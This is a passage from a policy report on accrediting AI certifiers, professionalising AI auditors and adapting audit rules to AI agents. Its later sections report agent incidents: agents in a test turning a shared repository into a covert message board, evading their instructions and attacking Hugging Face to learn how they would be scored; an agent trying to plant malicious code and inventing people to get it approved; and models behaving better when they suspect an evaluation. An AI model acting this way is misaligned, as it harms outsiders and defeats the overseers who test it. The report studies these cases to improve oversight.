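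A certifier has 30 days to correct a critical fault, such as issuing a certificate without an audit. It has 60 days for a major fault and 90 for a minor one. NABCB can suspend a certifier's accreditation for up to six months, during which the certifier can't issue new accredited certificates. If NABCB withdraws accreditation, the certifier must wait at least a year to reapply. The American accreditor, ANAB, also suspends a certifier for at least 30 days before withdrawing accreditation for fraud, according to its *Termination or Withdrawal Due to Fraud, Concealment, False Information*. The certifier may appeal the procedure but not the evidence.

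Withdrawing a certifier's accreditation also hurts clients that did nothing wrong, because their certificates lose accredited status. The certifier has three months to help them move to another certifier or to replace the certificates. An accreditor may therefore hesitate to act against a certifier with hundreds of clients.

### What accreditation can miss

Certifiers pay for most of NABCB's assessments, so the accreditor has some of the same conflict of interest as the certifiers it assesses. NABCB may also refuse to renew the accreditation of a certifier that issues too few certificates. It needs to see enough of a certifier's work to judge it, but a certifier near the minimum would have a reason to approve a doubtful client.

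In the United States, certifiers can choose between accreditors. A-LIGN's *Quality Accreditation Matters* names three and warns that they are not equally good. A-LIGN is a certifier that chose ANAB, so it has an interest in that ranking. Still, its warning shows that companies could shop for a lenient accreditor as well as a lenient certifier.

Under regional agreements, accreditors assess one another and recognise each other's work. APAC's *Mutual Recognition Arrangement (MRA) Certificate* (2025) extended this recognition to NABCB's work on AI management systems from 12 August 2025. Nobody in this chain of reviewers, however, has to test the hiring software.

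Accreditation also may not show that a certifier understands a particular kind of AI. NABCB's *Accreditation Criteria for Artificial Intelligence Management System (AIMS)* (2026) do not divide accreditation by sector, so NABCB might watch a certifier audit a retailer's chatbot and then grant an accreditation that also covers hospitals using AI to detect cancer.

### Which certifiers have accreditation for ISO/IEC 42001?

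Certifiers have announced accreditations in several major countries:

- **United Kingdom:** UKAS gave its first accreditation to BSI, which BSI (2025) announced that November. LRQA has since gained one too, as has ISOQAR, according to Manufacturing Chemist's *ISOQAR among first UK bodies to gain UKAS accreditation* (2026).
- **Netherlands:** The Dutch accreditation council has accredited BSI.
- **United States:** ANAB accredited DEKRA (2025) in November 2025, DQS (2026) in February, BSI (2026) by March and ControlCase (2026) in August.
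- **India:** TÜV SÜD South Asia issues certificates under NABCB accreditation, including one reported in CRN Asia's *Mphasis achieves ISO/IEC 42001:2023 certification for responsible AI governance*.
- **Australia and New Zealand:** The two countries' joint accreditor has accredited A Good Certification Group, according to techpartner.news' *A Good Certification Group becomes accredited body for AI management standard* (2026).

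This list is incomplete, so buyers should check the accreditor's own register. Twelve more organisations were applying to UKAS in 2025, after a first group of seven. UKAS's *Artificial Intelligence Management Systems (AIMS)* reports that the pilot has ended and applications remain open.

Accreditation also takes time. UKAS accredited its first certifier almost two years after ISO/IEC 42001 appeared. ANAB opened its programme sooner, in January 2024, according to ANSI's *ISO/IEC 42001 AI Management Systems*. That was about a year and a half before the special rules for AI certifiers came out.

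### Why Britain put individuals first

In its 2025 roadmap, the UK government compared three ways to improve AI assurance: certifying or registering individual professionals, certifying the processes they use, and accrediting their firms. It decided to start with individuals.

Certifying a process could mean giving a quality mark to one firm's method of testing for bias. The government thought this would be slow and expensive. Certifying a cybersecurity product under the Common Criteria, an international scheme, takes six months to a year on average, and the cost has deterred many firms. Assurance firms also combine methods differently for each client. A quality mark might suggest that experts agree on a method when they don't, and make it harder for the firm to improve the method later.

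AI assurance firms were hard to accredit because there were few standards to assess them against, and their services vary so much that general requirements would be hard to write. The government considered accredited certification of management systems more feasible in the near term.

A lack of training hinders professional certification. Research by the government and the Alan Turing Institute found that firms train AI auditors themselves and that newcomers have no clear route into the work. The government therefore postponed regulating the profession and planned to begin with a voluntary code of ethics, a skills framework and a list of the information that reviewers need.

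This order is reasonable, but the lack of technical standards is a problem for professional exams too. An examiner can test whether candidates understand discrimination law or conflicts of interest, but will find it harder to mark an answer about how many trials a frontier model needs when experts disagree.

In June 2026, nine months after the roadmap, the government announced a consortium to do this work. BCS, the professional body for IT, leads the group and had earlier called for AI assurance professionals to register. BCS's *AI assurance leading a new profession responsibly* lists the members, which include UKAS, BSI, the National Physical Laboratory and the Ada Lovelace Institute, which researches the social effects of AI. The consortium's first-year tasks include the code, the skills framework and a registration process.

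By September, the work was under way, but Britain still had no agreed skills framework or professional body for AI assurance, according to techUK's *One year on* (2026). The National Physical Laboratory had launched a Centre for AI Measurement to help make results comparable.

Companies have considerable influence over the consortium. techUK, the technology industry's trade body, leads the consortium's industry advisory group. *DSIT's AI Assurance Roadmap Takes its Next Step* (techUK, 2026) promises that companies "building, buying and deploying AI" will have a voice throughout. Reviewers need to know what evidence companies can provide, but companies that will be reviewed shouldn't decide how much is enough.

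### Qualifications and discipline

Groves and colleagues interviewed practitioners and experts, who broadly agreed that AI assurance requires technical knowledge, legal knowledge and experience of managing risk. The interviewees disagreed about how much of each a practitioner needs and who should certify it, and some warned that certification might not make practice more consistent. Groves and colleagues recommend separate tracks for different specialisms, since a reviewer of bank lending needs different knowledge from a reviewer of social media.

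PECB already offers a UKAS-accredited certification for people who lead ISO/IEC 42001 audits, which fills part of the gap the British government found in 2025. TRECCERT offers one accredited by ANAB. Both certifications cover auditing management systems, so holding one doesn't show that a person can test a ranking model.

Two groups have tried to organise AI auditors more broadly. ForHumanity, a non-profit, has volunteers draft audit criteria, and it trains and certifies individuals to apply them. The International Association of Algorithmic Auditors brings practitioners together to develop shared standards of practice. Neither can stop a non-member from selling audits, so expulsion is a weak punishment unless clients or the law require membership.

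In *Building Justified Trust in AI Assurers*, the non-profit coalition Partnership on AI calls for stronger professional bodies that would regularly reassess members' competence, keep a public register, protect whistleblowers, investigate complaints and publish the outcomes. It also wants members to carry professional insurance once suitable policies exist.

Its most useful suggestion may be a clause that lets the professional body see client information. If an engineer complains that an auditor of the hiring software never ran the tests described in the report, the professional body can't tell who is right without the auditor's files. But the auditor can't promise access to files that a client's contract keeps secret, so each audit contract would need a matching clause.

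### Would a profession shut people out?

Some of the most useful scrutiny of AI comes from people who don't sell audits. Students searched for the missing bias audits in New York, and academics have exposed weaknesses in benchmarks. Exam fees, compulsory insurance and membership rules could exclude people like them but would hardly affect a large accounting firm. NABCB normally doesn't accept partnerships or sole proprietors as certifiers.

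Professionals could also define competence too narrowly. If they base the skills framework on cybersecurity and internal audit, a researcher who understands how hiring tests disadvantage disabled people may not qualify. The British government says the field needs diversity to challenge the assumptions built into AI systems.

Without professional standards, anyone can sell an audit. Shea Brown of the audit firm BABL AI makes this point in Fathom's *Who Evaluates the Evaluators?*, saying that clients "can't really tell who's legitimate". An impressive online profile doesn't show whether someone has ever done the work. Brown would build accreditation first. As an established auditor, he could gain if accreditation excluded competitors, but his description of the buyer's problem seems right.

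Both sides could get most of what they want if the rules applied to paid opinions but not to research. People who sell opinions for others to rely on would have to register and accept discipline, while anyone could still test a product and publish the results. California's register comes fairly close to this because it covers only audits related to compliance with state law.

Legal protection for researchers needs similar care. Brundage and colleagues want safe harbours for good-faith safety research and auditing, provided auditors follow established best practices. If "best practices" came to mean holding a professional certificate, the people most in need of protection could lose it. Partnership on AI also asks funders to support non-profit reviewers, because permission to test a system helps little if a group can't afford to test it.

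### Inspecting finished reviews

Accreditors and professional bodies mostly judge whether a reviewer can do good work. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which Congress created in 2002 after the Enron and WorldCom scandals, also checks audits that American accountants have completed.

Every year, the PCAOB inspects firms that audit more than 100 listed companies. It inspects other firms at least once every three years. Its inspectors select some of a firm's audits, largely based on risk, then read the working papers and question the people who did the work to check whether the firm had enough evidence for its opinion. The PCAOB publishes the deficiencies it finds in audits, but it keeps criticisms of a firm's quality control secret if the firm fixes the problems within 12 months.

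The PCAOB can fine firms and individuals, bar people from audit work, and revoke the registration a firm needs to audit listed companies. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the financial markets regulator, approves the PCAOB's rules and can review its sanctions.

The PCAOB's record is mixed. It reported that auditors lacked sufficient evidence for their opinions in 46 per cent of the audits it inspected in 2023 and 39 per cent in 2024. These figures don't represent all audits, because inspectors look for risky ones. An opinion without enough evidence may also still be correct. But poor audits are clearly not rare, even after two decades of inspections.

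The evidence on whether inspections help is better. Some countries refused to let the PCAOB inspect their auditors. In a 2016 study of foreign companies listed in the United States, the accounting researcher Phillip Lamoreaux found that auditors the PCAOB could inspect were more likely than those it could not to warn that a client might fail and to report serious weaknesses in its controls. The countries may have differed in other ways, but the result suggests that auditors work harder when inspectors may read their files.

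### An overseer for AI auditors

Brundage and colleagues propose a similar "auditor of auditors" for frontier AI. It would be a non-profit that could revoke an auditor's accreditation, and the government would give final approval to its standards. They hope this would combine public authority with the speed of a private organisation. They also propose an accreditation programme with several tiers and endorsements for specialities, so an auditor might qualify to assess cybersecurity but not biological risks.

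An overseer of AI auditors would need to inspect their records, but limits on copying and note-taking like those in Illinois could leave auditors with none. The developer would have to keep the evidence and the tested version of the model available. An inspector could then rerun part of a test, much as the engineering colleges in Gujarat repeated pollution readings.

Creating this body would probably take legislation and years of work. In the meantime, Brundage and colleagues want AI companies, philanthropists, investors and insurers to pay for public assessments of how good audits and auditors are. These assessments could expose careless audits but couldn't stop auditors from selling them.

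| | Accreditation | Profession | Public overseer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | UKAS took almost two years after ISO/IEC 42001 appeared | A voluntary code may take a year, and effective discipline much longer | Slow to create, but can inspect any review once it exists |
| Cost | Reviewers pay fees and pass them on to clients | Cheap at first; exams, insurance and investigations add to the cost | Highest: the PCAOB's 2025 budget was about $400 million |
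| Capture by industry | Reviewers pay accreditors and can sometimes choose them | Members may protect each other, and companies may influence standards | A levy protects its income, but inspectors may come from the industry |
| Need for settled standards | High | Moderate: ethics can come before technical exams | High for judging methods, low for punishing dishonesty |

An overseer could start work before technical standards are complete, because it could punish invented results, hidden payments or missing records without a theory of model evaluation. It could judge methods later. Until there is an overseer, accreditation is the most practical check on certifiers, and a voluntary code could at least give evaluators some common rules of conduct.

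### Ties that financial rules miss

Overseers and the firms they inspect often hire from the same small group of people. Between 2015 and 2017, KPMG obtained confidential lists of the audits that PCAOB inspectors planned to examine, with help from former PCAOB staff it had hired. It then reworked some of the audit files. The SEC fined KPMG $50 million in 2019.

In frontier AI, evaluators and developers often share former employers, funders and friends, as Bak-Coleman's criticism of the evaluators' forum showed. They may also agree on which risks matter. Evaluators can depend on these networks for work, too. Fathom reports that large companies looking for an evaluator call one of a handful of recognised names. An evaluator with no shares in a developer and no fee from it may still not want to embarrass former colleagues or lose its reputation for being reasonable among people who might recommend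 it.

A shared outlook can be harder to notice than friendship because it doesn't feel like pressure. It doesn't always favour the developer, since evaluators who fear an AI catastrophe may be harsher than other experts.

Shared assumptions weaken the protection that several evaluators are supposed to provide. Suppose each of three evaluators has a 30 per cent chance of missing a fault. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that all three miss it is 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3, or 2.7 per cent. If the same assumption causes all of them to miss it, the chance is still 30 per cent.

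Cooling-off periods deal with recent jobs but not with old friendships or beliefs, and barring reviewers for their opinions would do more harm than the bias it was meant to prevent. Reviewers could instead disclose their main past employers and funders, include someone from another field on each team, and let that person publish a dissent. An overseer could also ask which risks a review left out and who decided to omit them. University researchers and civil society groups are often best able to notice such omissions, so a profession that excluded them would lose one of its few protections against overlooking the same risks.

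## Can these rules be applied to AI agents?

An AI agent pursues a goal over many steps by using tools and acting on other systems. Suppose the company that sells software for ranking job applicants turns it into an agent that reads applications, emails applicants and books interviews. The independence rules apply much as before, since a reviewer who owns shares in the company has the same reason to go easy on the agent as on the old software. The rules on scope, evidence and timing need more work because an agent's small errors can add up over a long task, its parts change often, and testing it can harm strangers.

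### What the conclusion must name

An agent is a model plus tools, permissions and instructions, and a change to any of them can change its behaviour. One employer might let a hiring agent reject applicants by itself, while another using the same agent requires a manager to approve each rejection. A review of the second arrangement provides little evidence about the first. The reviewer's conclusion therefore has to name the model's version, the tools, the instructions, and the actions the agent may take without approval.

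Kalkar and colleagues want each finding to apply to a defined service or decision process, never to a developer, a model family or a brand. They think a finding should not carry over automatically to another workflow, country or group of users. Rumman Chowdhury, one of the paper's authors, told Fathom that marketing the same product to under-18s instead of adults would completely change what an evaluator has to look for.

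Applying this rule strictly would be expensive, because a vendor with 300 customers, each with its own settings, would need 300 reviews. A reviewer could instead test a defined range of settings, and the conclusion would cover every customer whose settings fall within it. The range should include tight settings as well as loose ones, because an agent that can't finish its task in the permitted way may look for another.

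### Reliable steps, unreliable tasks

Suppose the hiring agent takes 50 steps to fill an interview schedule and gets each step right 99 per cent of the time. If the steps are independent and one mistake spoils the schedule, the chance of completing the task correctly is 0.99⁵⁰, or about 61 per cent. To complete it correctly 95 per cent of the time, the agent would have to get about 99.9 per cent of steps right.

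A test of single steps can therefore look thorough and still leave a lot of doubt about the whole task. Even if a step passes 300 trials without failing, its true failure rate could be about 1 per cent. If all 50 steps failed that often, the agent would spoil almost four schedules in ten.

The steps in a real task are seldom independent. An agent may notice that it has booked two people for the same hour and fix the mistake, which makes the true success rate higher than the calculated rate. Or it may confuse two applicants called Maria Silva at step 3 and send messages to the wrong one for the remaining 47 steps. Reviewers can only measure how often each happens by running the complete task, and they have to run it repeatedly because the same agent can act differently on the same input.

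Complete runs are slow, and each provides only one result. If 61 of 100 runs succeed, the 95 per cent margin of error is still nearly 10 percentage points. Reviewers must also count harm separately from success, because an agent could fill the schedule perfectly but email one applicant's medical details to another.

Shea Brown of BABL AI told Fathom that agents are the hardest systems to test because they can encounter so many situations. If the company has not built a way to repeat tests, Brown said, an outside auditor can at best attack the agent to look for faults, or test small components and then judge that the whole is "probably safe to use". Component tests help find the cause of a failure, but an auditor who has run only these tests should not give an opinion on the whole agent.

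### When a conclusion should lapse

An ISO/IEC 42001 certifier normally returns once a year. That may be often enough to check a company's procedures, but if the hiring-software company changes its agent's model every two months, the model will have changed six times by the next visit.

Brundage and colleagues note that an audit conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks. They want auditors to state the assumptions behind each finding, and the finding to lapse automatically when an important assumption no longer holds. Auditors would review slow-changing matters such as governance periodically, do extra reviews after major releases or serious incidents, and use automated monitoring for things that change quickly, such as an agent's settings.

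Somebody still has to decide which changes are material, meaning important enough that the conclusion no longer applies. The company knows about every change first, but it has an interest in calling them minor. Under the AI Act, a notified body decides whether a reported change to a biometric system requires a new assessment. This is a better arrangement, but the body depends on the company to report the change.

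The reviewer should probably state in the report which changes would invalidate its conclusion, before anyone knows which changes the company will want to make. A new model version, a new tool or a wider permission could invalidate it automatically. For smaller changes, such as a reworded instruction, the company could rerun a fixed set of tasks and report the result to the reviewer. With 200 independent tasks in each run, a fall in the success rate from 90 to 82 per cent would be larger than chance usually produces. A fall from 90 to 86 per cent could easily be chance, so this check would miss some real declines. The reviewer should decide borderline cases and have access to a complete log of changes.

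Part of a conclusion can often still hold after an agent changes, which matters because buyers would have little use for a conclusion that lapsed after every change. For instance, replacing the calendar tool would invalidate a finding about how accurately the agent books interviews but might not affect one about who can read its stored emails.

### Evidence that several companies hold

The developer of the hiring agent's model knows how it trained and tested the model, the supplier of the email tool knows the tool's security faults, and the employer sets the agent's permissions and sees what happens to applicants. Kalkar and colleagues point out that companies using AI rarely have the information from its developer that they need to evaluate it in their own setting.

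Accountants have two ways to handle a similar problem in SOC 2 reports, when a service provider relies on subcontractors. Under the carve-out method, the report identifies the subcontracted service but leaves the subcontractor's controls out of the examination. It lists the controls that the provider assumes the subcontractor has, and the accountant checks how the provider monitors the subcontractor. Under the inclusive method, the accountant also examines the subcontractor's relevant controls, which requires the subcontractor's cooperation. Reports can also list controls that customers must operate themselves, such as closing the accounts of staff who leave.

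The carve-out method works well for a data centre, because a software company can reasonably assume that the data centre locks its doors and can ask for evidence that it does. It works badly for an agent's model, because the model determines most of what the agent does, and a report that excluded it would leave out most of the subject.

A reviewer can combine the two methods. The reviewer should test the assembled agent, whoever made its parts, but the report can carve out matters such as how the developer trained the model. The report should list every assumption about what it leaves out, including that the developer won't replace the model without notice. It should also list what employers have to do, such as keeping the manager's approval switched on.

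Testing the whole agent matters because parts that work as designed can be dangerous together. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes a case from July 2026, when OpenAI was testing agents that it meant to keep isolated from one another. The agents could all install software from the same internal repository, and they turned it into a message board. The repository's makers had not designed it to keep users apart. Reviewing the repository separately or testing one agent on its own might have found nothing wrong.

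### Keeping a test contained

About 1,200 agents used that message board, and roughly 700 of them later attacked Hugging Face, the model-hosting company. They were mainly looking for information about how a program would score their test. According to Fortune (2026), Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July, but OpenAI did not find evidence that its agents were responsible until 20 July. Fortune (2026) reported in early August that Anthropic searched its records after OpenAI's case became known and found three unrelated cases.

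Outside evaluators have had the same problem. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) ran a cybersecurity challenge 122 times with seven models. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes 19 unsanctioned actions that agents took against real people and organisations in 10 of those runs. In the worst case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented people to press for its approval, but a human maintainer refused to approve it. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, but it admitted that several cases came close and that avoiding harm in them depended on people being alert.

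The figures also support repeated testing. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 went beyond its task in nine of its 43 runs, according to the company's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). If all the runs had been alike, an evaluator would have had a 79 per cent chance of seeing nothing wrong after one run, and about a 10 per cent chance after ten.

Independence rules protect people who rely on a report. They do nothing for a stranger whose software project an agent attacks during the test, so reviewers of agents need a further duty to contain their tests. The 2026 cases suggest what it should include:

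- Reviewers should give an agent access to the live internet only if they can justify it. AISI had left access open on purpose, to match what a human attacker would have.
- Someone, or some program, has to watch each run and be able to stop it. AISI noticed its incident through general security monitoring, which flagged unusual traffic leaving a test machine.
- Reviewers should check that the task is possible. The makers of the test OpenAI used estimate that 30 to 40 per cent of its targets can't be broken into in the intended way, and agents with impossible tasks often began looking for ways to cheat. In another AISI test, which a mistake in the setup had made unsolvable, a model ran code on an outside service to try to reach AISI's own systems.
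- Containment can't depend on instructions alone. AISI had not told its agents to leave outsiders alone, but OpenAI's agents had instructions to use one specified method and spent days looking for ways around them.
- The reviewer needs a plan for stopping all runs and warning the people affected. AISI stopped its runs within an hour of the alert and later worked with the software platform GitHub to contact users.

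AISI paused its riskiest cybersecurity tests and was able to resume most evaluation work around the start of October, according to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). By then it had tightened internet access, added live monitoring and changed how it designs tests. The Australian government has also published guidance, *Securing AI testing environments*.

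Containment makes tests less realistic. An agent on a closed network may never show what it would do with an email account and a list of real people. A simulated internet is a reasonable compromise, but reviewers should disclose it in their report, since an agent may treat simulated people differently from real ones.

An accident also creates a new conflict of interest. AISI investigated its own incident, so it had to judge its own earlier decisions, including leaving internet access open. It published an unflattering account of them and said it intended to have METR review the incident independently. A contract to test agents could require an independent review whenever a test affects outsiders.

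Reviewers also have to protect the access that developers give them. Attackers stole METR's key to a developer's models and used it for three weeks, consuming about $600,000 in free credits, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Attackers Steal METR API Key and Burn $600,000 in AI Credits*. METR found no evidence that the attackers had obtained sensitive information.

### Agents that suspect a test

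A model that recognises that it is being tested may behave better than it otherwise would. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that in 96 per cent of cases in AISI's December testing, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether it behaves as its developer intends.

A model can raise the possibility of a test and then do exactly what it would have done anyway, so the figure does not mean that the model behaved differently in 96 per cent of cases. In Anthropic's audit of Mythos 5.2, a judge connected awareness of testing to a concrete choice in 43 per cent of transcripts, up from 36 per cent for an earlier model. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) criticises the audit for giving little or no estimate of how far this awareness changed the model's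 behaviour, or in which direction.

A small experiment suggests that an AI agent can behave much better when it is told it is being tested. peralice's *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2 took a forbidden shortcut in 34 per cent of runs on a task that tempted it to, but in only 7 per cent when the prompt began with a sentence saying the task was part of a benchmark. For the previous version, the same sentence only reduced the rate from 57 to 53 per cent. The author did the work in a couple of days, measured the effect of the sentence on a single task, and calls the result very tentative. But if a hiring agent took shortcuts in 34 per cent of real tasks and 7 per cent of obvious tests, a reviewer who ran 100 obvious tests would expect to find seven cases and underestimate the rate almost fivefold.

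Bad behaviour in a test is therefore stronger evidence than good behaviour. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the July incident in simulations. They advise evaluators not to dismiss bad behaviour even if a developer objects that the model misbehaved only because it thought the situation was a simulation. Mythos 5 often gave invalid reasons for concluding that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people.

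Good behaviour in tests is harder to interpret. A reviewer can report how often the model mentioned a test in its reasoning, vary the cues that might reveal a test to see whether the results change, and compare the results with records of ordinary use. The evidence for a hiring agent is much stronger if it treats applicants fairly both in 500 tests and in a sample of last month's real applications than if it has only been tested. But a model may recognise a test without mentioning it, and records of ordinary use don't exist before release. Reviewers have no accepted method for deciding how much to discount a good test result.

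### Can a model help investigate its own family?

After the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI let two METR staff members and a contractor from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, work at its offices for a total of six days. They took no fee but used about $400,000 of free OpenAI credits. These credits paid for GPT-5.6 Sol, which did most of the analysis. Copies of the same model made up about 5 per cent of the attacking agents, and an internal research model accounted for nearly all the rest.

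The investigators could hardly have read all of the roughly 1,300 transcripts themselves, because many were millions of tokens long. A transcript of 2 million tokens contains roughly 1.5 million words, which would take a person 100 hours to read at 250 words a minute. If every transcript were that long, reading them all would have taken about 130,000 hours, or a year's work for 65 people.

The arrangement involved several threats to independence. The published terms don't link the credits to the findings, but if OpenAI had withdrawn the credits, METR would have needed another way to pay for the work or to do it. Only OpenAI could switch off filters that had blocked some of the analysis, or raise the limit on how fast the investigators could use its model, which it raised tenfold over the six days. It could also remove non-public information from the report, although it agreed in advance that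 the investigators could describe their terms. The investigators state at the front of the report that, except where noted, OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions.

Wijk and colleagues also admit they considered whether a critical report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in future. This concern affected some of their drafting and redaction decisions, though they stand by their conclusions. Few reviewers are so candid about a self-interest threat, and knowing about it helps readers weigh the report.

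The use of GPT-5.6 Sol raises a problem that the accountants' five threats don't quite cover. It resembles self-review, but the reviewers had no part in the attack. They depended on an assistant that might be biased towards its own kind, and they describe three possible weaknesses:

- The model made mistakes. It missed a large amount of data when preparing an early chart and invented differences between two sets of transcripts.
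- It often accepted the viewpoint of the agent whose transcript it was reading. When an attacking agent gave a malicious change to some software a harmless description, the model's summary did not make clear that this was deceptive.
- It might have lied. The investigators noticed no case of this, but they aren't confident that they would have.

These observations don't show that the model favoured its own family. AI analysts may adopt the viewpoint of whatever they read, or the model may have been careless. To find out, a reviewer could give the same transcripts to models from several developers and compare their answers with those of people who had read a sample of them. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science already recommends that evaluators check automated graders for bias.

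Some safeguards are available now. A reviewer could plant 50 transcripts containing known deceptions among the real ones. If the model flagged 40 of them, it would probably miss around a fifth of similar cases. People could also read randomly chosen passages without seeing the model's summary first. A second model from another developer could repeat the most important analysis. OpenAI would be unlikely to want to send its secret transcripts to a competitor, but it could run another developer's downloadable model on its own premises, though that model might be somewhat less capable.

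The investigators tested whether their evidence was complete. OpenAI had first given them about 285 transcripts, selected by searching for signs of the break-in. After they pointed out the gaps, it provided a much larger set. They then picked 100 messages at random from the board and looked for the transcript behind each. They concluded that the set covered the agents responsible for well over 95 per cent of the activity. Accountants use similar checks for missing records, and this one didn't require trusting OpenAI's selection.

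An independent fund could buy the credits so that reviewers don't receive them as a gift from the developer. California's agency will soon face this question, since organisations designated under SB 813 may need similar amounts of computing (see *California is deciding who may verify AI*, on the California State Senate's website). Until such a fund exists, reports should treat free credits as payment and disclose their value, as METR did.

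Readers also have to notice what an investigation left out. This investigation did not cover OpenAI's safeguards, OpenAI's own inquiry or its plans to prevent another attack. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* mentions the outside assessment, but the investigators had not seen the report before publication and did not check its claims.

### Certificates and joint tests for agents

One certification scheme, AIUC-1, already covers AI agents themselves. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a start-up that insures agents, launched it in 2025. Its more than 50 controls cover areas such as security, reliability and safety. According to Zeltser's *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*, an audit firm collects evidence and writes the report, while AIUC tests the agent and repeats the tests every quarter between yearly audits.

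The scheme requires much more evidence about behaviour than ISO/IEC 42001. Sensiba, one of the scheme's audit firms, says that auditors must examine the agent's code, settings and logs as customers use them, and that the agent then faces thousands of hostile prompts. Buyers should still ask how many of those prompts were part of complete tasks. Schellman was the first firm authorised to do the audits, and BSI also offers the certificate through its *AIUC Agentic AI Certification*. Both also certify companies to ISO/IEC 42001.

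AIUC-1 doesn't define "AI agent", so the vendor chooses what to certify, including which tools and data the review covers. The vendor also chooses its auditor. In ordinary certification, separate bodies write the standard, accredit the certifier and issue the certificate. AIUC writes its own standard, accredits the auditors, runs the tests, issues the certificates and sells the insurance that certification makes available.

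AIUC's defence is that an insurer loses money when a certified agent fails. Its co-founder Rune Kvist compared the idea to car safety in Fortune (2025), pointing out that independent bodies, not Toyota, do the crash tests. The comparison is a fair argument against vendors testing themselves, but it doesn't settle whether AIUC is independent enough. A new insurer also needs customers, and it collects premiums long before most claims arrive. If a policy pays at most $1 million and an agent could cause $20 million of damage, the insurer has no financial reason to care about the other $19 million.

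There may be ties to developers as well. According to Mindgard's *AIUC-1 Explained*, an Anthropic co-founder invested in AIUC. Any report on an agent that uses Anthropic's models should disclose this investment.

AIUC could address much of the conflict by letting an outside body set the standard and accredit auditors, while continuing to test and insure. It could also publish claims data. If certified agents caused fewer losses than similar uncertified ones, buyers would have evidence of the certificate's value. Until then, buyers should ask for the latest quarterly results and check that the report names the agent, tools and model version they will actually use.

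Governments have not produced an equivalent scheme, but nine members of their international network took part in the 2025 joint test of agents, which covered leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cybersecurity. The results were most useful for learning how to test agents. A low safety score could partly reflect poor tool use, so evaluators have to read whole runs to tell harm from incompetence.

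The International Network has not yet turned such lessons into its own guidance. Its 2026 guide leaves out agents because they raise extra questions about reliability, the software that connects a model to its tools, and the closed test environment. It refers evaluators to METR and the American standards agency for more detail.

### Which rules carry over

| Existing rule or method | Does it carry over? | What a review of an agent needs |
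|---|---|---|
| Bans on shareholding and on fees tied to results | Unchanged | The same bans |
| Criteria set before the review | Unchanged | The same tests of suitability |
| Ban on reviewing one's own work | Unchanged | The same ban, including after an accident in the reviewer's own test |
| Statement of scope | With changes | Model version, tools, permissions and instructions |
| Sampling | With changes | Repeated complete runs, with harm counted separately |
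| Yearly surveillance | With changes | Triggers that end the conclusion early |
| Carve-out of subcontractors | With changes | A test of the assembled agent, and a list of assumptions about its parts |
| Protection of confidential information | With changes | Protection of outsiders from the test as well |
| Disclosure of payment | With changes | The value of free credits, and any AI model used in the analysis |
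| Conclusions from a clean test | No answer yet | A way to allow for agents that recognise tests |
| Professional judgement | No answer yet | A way to know when a reviewer may rely on a model's analysis |
| Liability for a wrong opinion | No answer yet | A division of responsibility between reviewer, developer and deployer |

Unclear liability could keep good reviewers from taking on agents at all. Fathom reports that liability is almost entirely unresolved for cases where an agent passes an independent evaluation and later causes harm. Suppose the hiring agent passes a review, the developer updates the model, the employer removes the manager's approval, and the agent then rejects every applicant over 60. A precise statement of scope would help the reviewer show that the review's conclusion no longer applied, but it would not settle how the developer and the employer should share the blame,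 or what the reviewer would owe if the fault had been there from the start.
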